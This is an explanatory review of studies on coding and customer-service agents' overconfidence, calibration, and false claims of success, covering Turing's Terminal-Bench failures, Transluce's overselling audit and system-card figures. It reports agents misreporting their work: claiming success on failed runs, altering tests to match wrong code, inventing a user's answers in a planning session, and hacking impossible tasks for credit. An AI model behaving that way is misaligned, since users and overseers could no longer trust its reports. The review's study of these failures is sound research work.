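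The AUROC matters more for a reviewer who is short of time. Suppose half of an agent's changes fail and the reviewer can read only half of them. Reading a random half would find 50% of the failures. Reading the half with the lowest estimates would find about 57% if the AUROC is 0.6 and 82% if it is 0.9, assuming that the estimates for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

### Three models on 100 tasks

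*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, when it could see only the issue and the original code, and again afterwards, when it could see the finished change. In a third version, the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs in the finished change before giving its estimate.

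| Model | Tasks completed | Average chance stated before | Stated after | Stated after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average in the table is at least 20 percentage points too high. The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for completed tasks were below 30%.

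Faulty tests can explain some of this gap. But even if tests had rejected a correct change on all of the roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks that OpenAI considers broken, the three success rates would rise only to about 65%, 52% and 57%. All three models' estimates after the work were still higher, though only slightly for Opus 4.5.

Favoring their own work doesn't alone explain the models' overconfidence. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own, and both models were overconfident about both sets of changes. A second opinion from another model would also have helped little. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues found that only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

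The second agent could read the code but not run it, so it lacked an important source of evidence. An agent that has just run its own tests might judge its work better, at least when the tests are good.

### Judging a task before and after the work

AUROC measures how well the same estimates separated successes from failures. Brackets contain 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

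| Model | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, despite having less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the model from what makes the task hard. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and cited the risk that it might get the setting's exact name wrong in Chromium, the underlying browser engine. After seeing the change, it raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the change failed.

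The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for the pattern is weak. The intervals are wide because each model completed only 22 to 35 tasks, and none of the before-and-after differences is statistically significant. Even if seeing the change made no difference, all three models would predict better before seeing it one time in eight, and their results aren't fully independent because they faced the same tasks. Measuring an AUROC near 0.6 to within 0.05 either way would take roughly 500 tasks, half of them successes.

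Combining the two estimates shows again that calibration and discrimination do not always improve together. Taking the higher estimate for each task gave the best AUROC for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but also the worst overconfidence. Taking the lower one reduced GPT's overconfidence from 39 points to 29 but left its AUROC at 0.57.

### Losing confidence midway

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when the working agent had taken 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. If confidence fell mainly in runs that were going wrong, a harness could stop those runs early and save the cost of finishing them.

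The agents' confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. It fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so a rule that stopped runs at low confidence would have stopped some that were going to succeed. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones.

Claude's average estimate passed its true success rate of 27% between the halfway and three-quarter marks, so testing its calibration at that point would have shown hardly any overconfidence. But its AUROC was 0.52 at both marks, so the estimates were almost useless for identifying failures. Gemini was a partial exception because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though its estimates stayed much too high.

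Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, got a different result by asking the working agent itself. They gave ten models the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new estimate of the chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they would complete, so their estimates at first got better at separating successes from failures. They then slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail as well.

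The two studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so it isn't clear why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. The reason may be that a working agent sees its own progress as it happens, while a second agent reads an unfinished record that may show more problems than results, but neither study tested this. Barkan and colleagues also found that four of the ten model setups, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting their work than at the first step, so it is too early to conclude that seeing the finished work makes an agent a worse judge.

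### Asking for bugs instead of approval

Telling the second agent to look for problems produced the best-calibrated estimates of those made after the work. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of a failed search fix for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find problems followed the data further, found that a later function would leave the new field out of the results, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

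Lowering an agent's estimates helps predict failures only if they fall more for bad changes than for good ones. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones. This improved its calibration because the original estimates were too high, but it added no information about which changes would fail. Subtracting 12 points from every estimate would have had much the same effect.

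The instruction may have helped the other two models distinguish failed tasks from successful ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. With so few successes, these differences could be due to chance. The p-values are 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude, both above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

The bug search cost $0.52 a task instead of $0.23, which is cheap if it finds real faults. For failed tasks, 45% of the estimates still put the chance of success at 70% or higher, down from 72% with the ordinary review. The written list of problems may be more useful to a programmer than the percentage, because a programmer can check each problem, such as whether OpenLibrary drops the field.

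Recalibration corrects the percentages with even less effort. Kaddour and colleagues tried Platt scaling, which uses known results to fit a curve that converts stated chances into realistic ones. It reduced GPT's average calibration error to about one percentage point, compared with 30 points for the bug search. Since GPT's original estimates barely separated successes from failures, the corrected ones were presumably nearly all close to 35%, much like Agent A's constant 50%.

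*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) also found that recalibration brought confidence scores much closer to the real success rates, but the recalibrated scores were hardly better than the average pass rate at predicting whether a given program would pass. The study covers four older open models that wrote single programs rather than working as agents, and it measured confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their own output.

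Agents need new information to better distinguish success from failure, and some of it may already be in the record of the run. When Grotov and Malykh asked Qwen3-Coder-480B how confident it was that the code in its next step would run without an error, its answers had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.59. A much smaller model, adapted to the agent's writing and combined with a simple predictor trained on past runs, reached about 0.77 from the agent's text alone. This method could flag steps likely to fail but didn't supply better ones. When they used it to block risky steps on SWE-bench Verified, fewer steps produced errors, but the share of tasks completed fell from 49% to 44%.

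### Whether failure makes an agent more cautious

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models become more careful about accepting a kind of job after repeatedly failing at it. They offered models nine short Python jobs in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1. For each job, the model saw the results of its earlier jobs, estimated its chance of success, and then decided whether to accept. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them, and told it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

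Suppose the three agents in the earlier example were offered their ten tasks as jobs under these rules. Agent A would earn nothing on average whether it accepted or declined them all. Agent C would accept the five it rated at 80% and earn $3. Agent B would accept all ten, since 90% looks like a good bet, and also earn nothing. If it learned to accept only the jobs it rated at 95%, it would earn $5. An overconfident agent can therefore gain a lot from experience, but only if it generally gives higher estimates to the tasks it is more likely to complete.

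Some models learned to decline more jobs. By the fifth job, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Profits also rose for the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, mainly because they took fewer jobs, not because they got much better at judging which ones they could do. Even after failing about half the time, all the models still put their average chance of success above 50%.

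The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their stated chances of success, which suggests that they used those estimates when deciding. But Barkan and colleagues had to turn off the models' reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved a short job before estimating its chances. A reasoning agent on longer tasks might learn more, but it would need a harness that recorded which earlier tasks had failed, and a person or program to identify those failures.

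In a separate test on 1,140 Python tasks, with no feedback, every model was again overconfident. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the GPT and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

### Misjudging speed and quality

Agents overestimate how often they'll succeed, but they also tend to overestimate how long they'll take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent models to forecast their running times on 222 tasks, including programming and office work, then timed them in separate runs with no time limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast was too high on 83% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra's on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's on 63%. Each model's median forecast was 15 minutes, but Sol's median run took only six.

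These time forecasts were more informative than the predicted chances of success. They rose roughly in proportion to the actual times, and Sol's averaged about three times the actual time for both short and long tasks. Dividing Sol's forecasts by three would remove most of that bias, though individual forecasts could still be far off.

In earlier experiments, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rebuild programs after seeing only the finished program and its documentation, and then to rate their work from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each rating with the share of hidden tests passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average, and their ratings had little to do with how well they had done on a particular program.

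Of the next models, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently rated itself too highly, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to work that passed fewer than half of the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, often by more than ten points. On the source code of PHP, a programming language, the two models scored 7% and 14.5%, though both had predicted about 70%.

Opus 5's low ratings look like an improvement, but there are other possible explanations. A reader of *your agents are not time aware*, an earlier post about the same experiments, commented that the researchers had asked Opus 4.8 for a score as part of the original task but asked Opus 5 in a new message afterwards. The separate question might have implied that something was wrong with the work. That can't fully explain the low ratings, because Sol got the same separate question and still overrated itself. Opus 5 also passed 96.8% of the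 tests on average, so it could have overrated itself by at most about three points overall, however badly it judged its own work.

### The newest models

Models can become better calibrated by completing more tasks, without getting better at predicting which ones they will fail. An agent that always predicts a 75% chance of success is overconfident by 40 percentage points if it completes 35% of its tasks and perfectly calibrated if it completes 75%. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, no better than chance. Lower success rates at the same stated confidence may partly explain why *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found more overconfidence in weaker models and in rarer programming languages such as COBOL and Prolog, although that study mostly used multiple-choice questions and older models.

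No published study appears to have measured both calibration and discrimination on coding tasks with a model released since mid-2026. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's quality ratings come closest, but they are estimates of a test score, not of the chance of success. Kaddour, Barkan and their colleagues measured both, but with models from 2025 or earlier, which complete far fewer tasks than current ones.

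The best recent evidence comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers removed 13 that had already been solved or had other flaws. The model had given itself an average chance of 62% on the remaining 87, but it solved nine, or about 10%.

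Its AUROC was 0.71, higher than any of the scores in Kaddour and colleagues' study. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. Someone with time for only 17 problems would have done much better by following its ranking than by choosing at random. But with only nine successes, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Unsolved mathematics is also much harder than most programming, so coding agents can't be assumed to have the same 52-point gap.

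## Why agents declare success on failed work

In ordinary use, a coding agent runs some check of its own and then reports that the work is done, without being asked how likely it is to be correct. On hard tasks, agents run such checks and claim success about as often when the work is wrong as when it is right. The main explanation is that the agent bases both the code and the check on the same reading of the task. If it misreads the task, it writes a test that expects the same wrong behavior as its code, so the test passes and the agent reports success.

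### How a misreading passes its own test

Suppose an agent misreads the Django issue as covering only the ASCII validator. It corrects that validator's pattern and writes a test that tries a username ending in a line break. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, as a careful programmer would want. The Unicode validator still accepts usernames that end in a line break, but the agent has no reason to test it because it has treated that validator as outside the task.

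If the agent had mistyped the new pattern, the same test would have failed and the agent could have fixed it. But an agent's own tests only check whether the code does what the agent intended, so they can pass even when the agent set out to build the wrong thing.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) describes a case from engineering simulation. The task was to write code that calculates the stress in a material that hardens as it deforms. The model Kimi K3 misinterpreted one of the material's parameters, then used the same misinterpretation to calculate the expected results for its tests. The code passed those tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

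Agents often make the decisive mistake early in a failed run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs by seven models from 2025. Half of the runs had gone wrong by step 7, but the typical run showed no sign of it until about step 16. By then, an agent may have built both its code and its tests on the mistake.

### Turing's 2,980 failures

The largest set of such cases comes from Turing, a company that sells data for training and testing agents. Its August 2026 article, *Terminal-Bench 3.0: Why capable agents fail confidently*, covers the 45 hardest tasks in Turing's own Terminal-Bench 3.0 set. Turing tested ten configurations, each a model with a particular harness and reasoning setting, eight times on every task, for 3,600 runs. After removing faults in the harness and verifier, Turing traced 2,980 failures to the agent.

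| What went wrong | Failures | Share | Tasks | Claimed success after own check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the problem | 1,143 | 38.4% | 18 | 65% |
| Left out a stated requirement | 857 | 28.8% | 13 | 60% |
| Missed a stated numerical target | 659 | 22.1% | 10 | 77% |
| Broke when operations overlapped or repeated | 267 | 9.0% | 4 | 67% |
| Delivered nothing usable | 54 | 1.8% | 17 | 0% |

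In 65.4% of the failures, the agent concluded that its own check had passed and claimed success. In one clinical task, for example, the agent applied the right rule to the wrong group of patients, then checked the output against its own version of the rules.

The shares in the table mostly reflect the traps in Turing's tasks, so they are weaker evidence about agents than they seem. The first four types cover 18, 13, 10 and 4 tasks, which add up to the full set of 45, so each task apparently counts towards one main type of failure. The 18 tasks with a misreading trap make up 40% of the set and produced 38% of the failures, and the other three types match their share of the tasks just as closely. A different set of tasks could give a very different split.

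The last column is more useful, and two of Turing's cases show how a real check can still miss the fault. In the first, the agent worked on a key-value store, a simple database that keeps copies of each entry on several machines. When a user deletes an entry, the store replaces it with a marker called a tombstone. If one machine is offline during the deletion, it comes back with the old value, while the others have only the tombstone. The next read compares the copies and repairs any that differ. Repair code that checks for tombstones will remove the old value, but if it ignores them, it may treat the value as missing from the other machines and copy it back to them.

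The agent's code ignored the tombstones, the markers that record deletions, so a deleted key came back. In its final message, the agent reported that all 14 of its end-to-end tests had passed, with the same output five times in a row, but none of those tests included a machine that had missed a deletion.

The second case was a program that splits its work into chunks and runs them in parallel. Its output shouldn't depend on which task gets which chunk. The agent ran the program 100 times and correctly reported that the results were identical to the last byte. But it had assigned the chunks the same way every time, so its test couldn't reveal the problem the verifier found, which was that the output changed with the assignment.

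*VerifierBench* (2026) calls a similar habit "confirmatory self-testing". Agents wrote programs to grade other agents' work, then tested these graders only on solutions the graders already accepted. One grader for a Django task restricted which files a solution could change without justification, and testing it on more solutions that changed only the permitted files would never have exposed the problem.

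### Misread tasks and missing tests

An agent can also declare false success because it skipped a required check, rather than because of a shared misreading. In one of Turing's forecasting tasks, the agent correctly reported that its output had 2,400 rows, no missing values and sensible levels. But the task set a limit on the forecast's error, and the agent never calculated it.

Agents' tests may omit relevant cases more often than they repeat the code's errors. Hamdi and colleagues analysed 249 failed submissions by six models. In 73.1% of them, the tests left out relevant cases, such as irregular shapes or other kinds of load, and in 28.5% the tests shared an error with the code. In 12%, the agent changed a test or explained away its result to fit the code. Kimi K3, for instance, replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its own wrong answer. These categories overlap,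 and AI judges assigned them, so the exact shares are uncertain.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a capable agent that had precise instructions and whose code and tests shared no misreading of them. Its document-storage program correctly tied certain keys to the user who made the request, but its tests never checked this. When the researchers deliberately tied the keys to the login session instead, all the agent's tests still passed, so passing them was no evidence that the original code handled the keys correctly.

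Clearer instructions may therefore prevent some misreadings, but unclear instructions aren't the whole cause. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build software features in stages and ran hidden tests after each stage. One sample covered 60 stages where the agent's own tests were meant to cover every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The first failed expectation was explicit in the specification in 34 of these stages, implied by the specification in 12, and implied by the existing code in 14.

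An agent can also stop after making real progress. Snorkel AI's *Why Frontier Agents Fail Real Engineering Work* (2026) describes a task with three reported faults in a program that groups users' activity into sessions. Agents typically fixed the symptom easiest to reproduce and declared the job finished. Snorkel AI also sells training data, but the pattern resembles the half-corrected Django bug.

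If part of the problem is that the same model writes both the code and the tests, having a different model write the tests should help. Hamdi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the code and Claude Fable 5.1 write the tests. Fable could run the program but couldn't see its source code. The pair had an estimated 88.8% chance of succeeding three times out of three, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote code alone in a single pass. The pair also had the advantage of being able to run and revise its code, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from independent testing.

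### What a claim of success is worth

Turing also compared agents' behaviour in passing and failing runs. Its counts imply that at most about 17% of the 3,600 runs passed. Bayes' rule, starting from 17%, gives the chance that a run was correct after each signal.

| What the agent did | Passing runs | Failing runs | Chance of success given this signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a check | 76.4% | 76.8% | 16.9% |
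| Claimed success | 80.6% | 84.3% | 16.4% |
| Hedged or mentioned a gap | 7.1% | 3.7% | 28.2% |

In 1,000 such runs, 170 would pass and 830 would fail. The agents would claim success in about 137 of the passing runs (0.806 × 170) and 700 of the failing ones (0.843 × 830). About 16% of those 837 claims would be true, slightly less than the 17% of all runs that pass, so a claim of success makes a pass very slightly less likely. A hedge is a better sign of a pass than a claim of success is, but agents hedged in only about 4% of runs. These figures combine ten configurations, so one model's claims could be more informative than the average.

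On easy tasks, most claims of success would be true because most of the work is right. If 90% of runs passed and agents claimed success at the same rates, 89.6% of the claims would be true. Users could usually rely on these claims, but the claims wouldn't help them identify the failed runs.

The rates may also be different on easy tasks, which leave less room for misreading, so more of the remaining errors may be ordinary bugs that the agent can see. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), where agents write code to control robots, the most successful setup completed 55 of 75 attempts. It claimed success on 54 of those and admitted 14 of its 20 failures, so at least 90% of its success claims were true, compared with its 73% success rate. Two less successful setups admitted only 37% and 29% of their failures.

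Turing's choice of tasks also hides some of the value of checking. If a check finds an error and the agent fixes it, the run passes and isn't among the failures. Luo, Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by grading each agent's first complete solution as well as its last in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026). They ran ten models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is much easier than version 3.0. On average, 32% of first solutions were correct, compared with 57% of final ones.

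When agents checked their first solution and reported an error, they were right 93% of the time. Only 52% of the solutions they passed were correct. That is still a useful improvement on the 32% of all first solutions that were correct, but the agents missed almost four in ten wrong solutions. GPT-5.5 caught only half of its wrong solutions, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%, perhaps because a stronger model's remaining errors are harder to spot.

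A passing last test was a weaker sign of success in the study by Wang and colleagues, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the agent's last test passed, the hidden tests for the new behaviour also passed in 52.7% of stages, barely above the 50.4% for all stages. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or already broken, but it had checked this by running the test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321.

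Asking agents for more tests may not help. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told four models to write new test files either more or less often on SWE-bench Verified. The number of issues each model solved didn't change significantly.

### False success among older models and in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success on two other benchmarks. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and music, then record whether they succeeded. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status.

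That figure is a share of only some failures. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they never recorded a failure, and also left out runs that stopped without recording anything. The two remaining designs had 1,042 such runs. If all of those failed, agents falsely claimed success in about 49% of their failures. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old.

In Advani's counts, the two designs recorded success 2,014 times, and 589 of those claims (29%) were true. Among all their runs with a recorded status, 24% succeeded, so runs that claimed success had a success rate about five percentage points higher than runs overall. All 454 admissions of failure were correct. False claims made up 88% of the failures on AppWorld's easiest tasks and 70% on its hardest, so easier work doesn't necessarily make agents admit more of their failures.

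The other benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service and involves no programming. Newer models failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and in 616 of those failures (36%, or about 6% of all runs) the agent told the customer it had done something it hadn't. The share of failures with such a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so a model that reasons at length isn't necessarily more truthful.

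False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the system. An independent check may discourage false claims, but the telecom tasks may also have differed in other ways that explain the gap.

### Asking another model to judge

Having a second model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded was unreliable in Advani's tests on tau2-bench. Among five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, didn't raise the best score. The agents' confident wording seems to have misled the judges, and Sonnet 4.5 did better when Advani removed the agent's closing message.

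A simple program that searched for telltale words and phrases scored 0.83. If reviewers could read only a tenth of the runs, they would find 72% of the false successes using the program's ranking, compared with 13% using the best judge's. About half of the runs the program flagged would be false alarms.

Advani reports that the judges scored even lower on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54. The judges were asked whether the agent had completed the task, and the AUROC measured how well their answers separated false successes from admitted failures. The agent had failed in both groups, so a perfect judge would have given the same answer for both and scored about 0.5. The low score therefore doesn't show that the judges were bad at recognizing failure.

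Judges can do better when the evidence is plain. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents operated robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82% of its failed attempts and Codex in 71%. A fresh judge saw only the final images that the agent had already received, and recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. These figures don't count false alarms, so a judge that rejected everything would score 100%. But they suggest that agents often receive evidence of failure and don't use it, which is a different problem from misreading the task.

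### Errors that raise no alarm

Agents notice some errors far more readily than others. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran saw this in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), where they had agents run a fictional company in Odoo, business software for managing sales, stock and staff records. The agents, built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote and ran code to carry out 20 scenarios, such as filling two furniture orders within a budget and a deadline.

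A wrong field name or a badly formed request produced an error message that the agent could act on, but a bad business decision usually didn't. For example, one policy allowed orders only from American suppliers. Odoo stores each supplier's country, but the agent's code looked for names containing words such as "American" or "Northern". The code ran without errors and could have approved a foreign company whose name contained one of those words.

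In another scenario, an agent had to scrap water-damaged circuit boards. It assumed they were in a fridge, searched for a fridge that didn't exist, found no boards, and concluded that someone had already thrown them away. The search worked, and its empty result seemed to support the false assumption.

Agents almost always reported success, whether their solution was good, poor or wrong. Ivanov and colleagues give no count of the false reports, and they tested only two models. The difference between the two types of error is still convincing because it follows from how the software works. Odoo rejects requests it can't process, but it can't detect when a valid order breaks a rule in the agent's instructions.

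### Whether training is to blame

Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training made agents treat code that runs as a finished job. In training on programming tasks, a model gets frequent, clear feedback on whether scripts run and tests pass. It might learn to rely on these as signs of success even when the real aim is to follow a purchasing policy. In a study by Ma and colleagues, agents passed every available test without building the requested library, which fits this explanation.

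Benchmark scoring suggests a related cause. Scale AI, another data company that contributed tasks to Terminal-Bench 3.0, notes that scoring ignores the agent's own account of its work. If developers score training runs the same way, an agent that fails gets a zero whether it admits the failure or claims success. Such training would reward correct work but give the agent no direct reason to report failures truthfully.

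No one has directly tested either explanation, and some of the evidence fits them poorly. The AppWorld models date from around 2024, when developers probably trained models less heavily on running code, yet these models falsely claimed success in most of the failures Advani counted. The customer-service agents also falsely claimed success, though they wrote no code.

Another, simpler explanation doesn't depend on training. Agents repair many of the errors that trigger warnings, so the errors left at the end are mostly ones that triggered none. An agent would then claim success on most of its failures even if it took every warning seriously. But this explanation is also incomplete, because agents in FeatureArc dismissed failed tests and agents in RUIBench overlooked visible failures. When RUIBench reported failed robot actions to the agent, the share of failed attempts that ended in a completion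 claim fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

A developer could test the training explanation by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, scoring one only on its work and the other on both its work and whether its final message was true. If the second copy made far fewer false claims on new tasks with silent errors, scoring only the work would be a likely cause of those claims.

Luo and colleagues tried something close to this, though they trained models to check their work better rather than to report it truthfully. They had three small Qwen models produce first solutions, had a stronger model check and repair them, and trained the small models on those checks and repairs. The small models' success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. Training can therefore make up for some poor checking, whatever caused it.

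## Whether newer models report their work more truthfully

In about two thirds of Turing's failures, the agent claimed success after its own check had passed. The claim was false but matched what the agent had seen, so it was an honest error. Other false reports contradict the agent's own record. An agent might run Django's tests, see one fail, and report that they all passed, or it might report that they passed without running them. Better tests can reduce honest errors, but they don't help when an agent misreports the results.

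Hidden tests aren't enough to distinguish these faults, because in both cases the work fails and the agent claims it succeeded. Someone has to compare the agent's messages with the trajectory, which records what the agent ran and the results.

### False reports in real coding sessions

In 2026, the research lab Transluce compared how truthfully older and newer models report their work, using 8,600 coding sessions. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of programmers' sessions with agents, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of agents. Transluce looked for "overselling", its term for when an agent's messages would give a reasonable user a more favorable impression of the work, or of how well the agent had checked it, than the record supports.

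Claude Opus 5 acted as the judge and followed a written procedure. It first listed the agent's claims about what it had done and what worked, then searched the record for evidence of each one, such as a test run to support "tests pass". A claim counted as overselling if the record contradicted it or if the agent said it had checked something it never checked, but only when the agent could easily have given an accurate report instead, such as "I did not run the tests". A warning excused the agent only if it named the specific gap, and a later correction didn't cancel a false claim.

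Transluce called a case severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant, such as reporting success after reading a failed test, or if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live. If the agent seemed to believe its claim and had some basis for it, the case wasn't severe. The researchers tried the procedure on 100 random sessions and rewrote it after reading cases that the judge had flagged. They then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue for the agent as strongly as it could in every severe case and then decide whether to overturn the verdict. They read the disagreements and revised the procedure again.

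The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. At that rate, a programmer who starts ten sessions a day would see one about every five or six working days. The true rate may be higher, because Transluce counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, and misleading omissions were hard to detect. The 1.8% is a share of all sessions, including those where the agent did the job properly, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport a failure.

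In one severe case, a user started a planning routine in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and save the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. After each one, the agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had picked a particular option. It saved these choices in a file and summarized the "decisions" for the user, who had never seen a question. The agent did not admit that it had been making up the answers until the user asked where they had come from.

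In one mild, borderline case of overselling, an agent added a link to a website's sidebar and listed it under "Verified working", although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login. The agent had written the code for the link and the update had gone live, so it was reasonable to guess that the link worked, but the agent presented that guess as something it had checked. The user could quickly check the claim by looking at the page.

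Transluce warns that readers can't use its figures to rank models. Each model's figures come from a different set of sessions, none of them randomly sampled, and programmers use different models for different jobs. A newer model could have a higher rate just because its users gave it harder work. Transluce says a fair comparison would require giving different agents the same tasks.

### Fewer failures or more honest ones

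Developers' documents contain several comparisons of old and new models on the same tasks. But false reports can become rarer either because the newer model reports more of its failures or because it fails less often.

Suppose an older model fails at 40 of 100 tasks and reports success on half of those failures. The table compares it with two possible successors that each fail at 10 of the tasks. All three models report success on every task they complete.

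| | Older model | Newer model, no more honest | Newer model, more honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| False claims of success | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| Share of failures with a false claim | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Share of success claims that are false | 25% | 5% | 1% |

The first successor makes 75% fewer false claims of success than the older model because it fails less often, although it is no more likely to admit a failure. Users still benefit, since 95% of its claims are true, compared with 75% for the older model. This benefit disappears on jobs at the limit of its ability. If it fails at 40 of 100 such jobs, it will falsely claim success on 20 of them, as many as the older model did on easier work.

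Impossible tasks separate the two explanations. Every model fails at them, so a drop in false claims can't come from greater ability.

### Tasks that nobody could complete

OpenAI used this method for its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the testing and safety document it published with the model. It gave agents coding tasks with an obstacle they couldn't remove, such as missing network access. The reasoning version of GPT-5 misled the user in about 17% of cases, compared with 47% for o3. In a large sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI estimated that 2.1% of GPT-5's responses were deceptive, compared with 4.8% of o3's.

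OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. The result therefore suggests that developers can train a model to report failure. However, the test resembled the training, and the result is weaker evidence about tasks that the model misreads, because misreading a task usually raises no error.

OpenAI has published less detail than Anthropic since then. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of that model's system card, Mowshowitz called the card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's recent ones. Most of the detailed figures for 2026 models are therefore about Claude.

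One of Anthropic's tests also used impossible coding problems, but it measured how often a model tried to "hack" them, meaning to get credit without solving them. *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the card for the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, reports a hack rate of 37.5% for that model and 45% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged hacking, the rates were 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. A model that hacks a test and tells the user hasn't lied, so the test measures faked results more than false reports.

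The improvement may also be smaller than it looks. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each condition had only 40 attempts. If so, the two models differed by three attempts with the plain prompt and seven with the warning, and chance could easily explain the first difference.

### Reports that contradict the record

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, compares more generations. A judge model read samples of each model's training runs and flagged runs where the final report contradicted what the model had done. Anthropic set the judge to flag only clear-cut cases, so it probably missed some contradictions. Most of the card's alignment tests used Mythos 5.1, the restricted version of the same model.

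On tasks all the models shared, the judge flagged 0.59% of runs by Opus 4.6 and 0.46% by Sonnet 4.6, both from early 2026. It flagged between 0.16% and 0.30% of runs by later models, and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1. Most of the improvement therefore came before Mythos 5.1, which did about as well as the best of its recent predecessors.

These are shares of all runs, so greater ability could explain part of the fall. If Mythos 5.1 failed about 70% less often than Opus 4.6 on these tasks, its rate would have dropped from 0.59% to 0.18% without any change in honesty. The numbers also come from models still in training.

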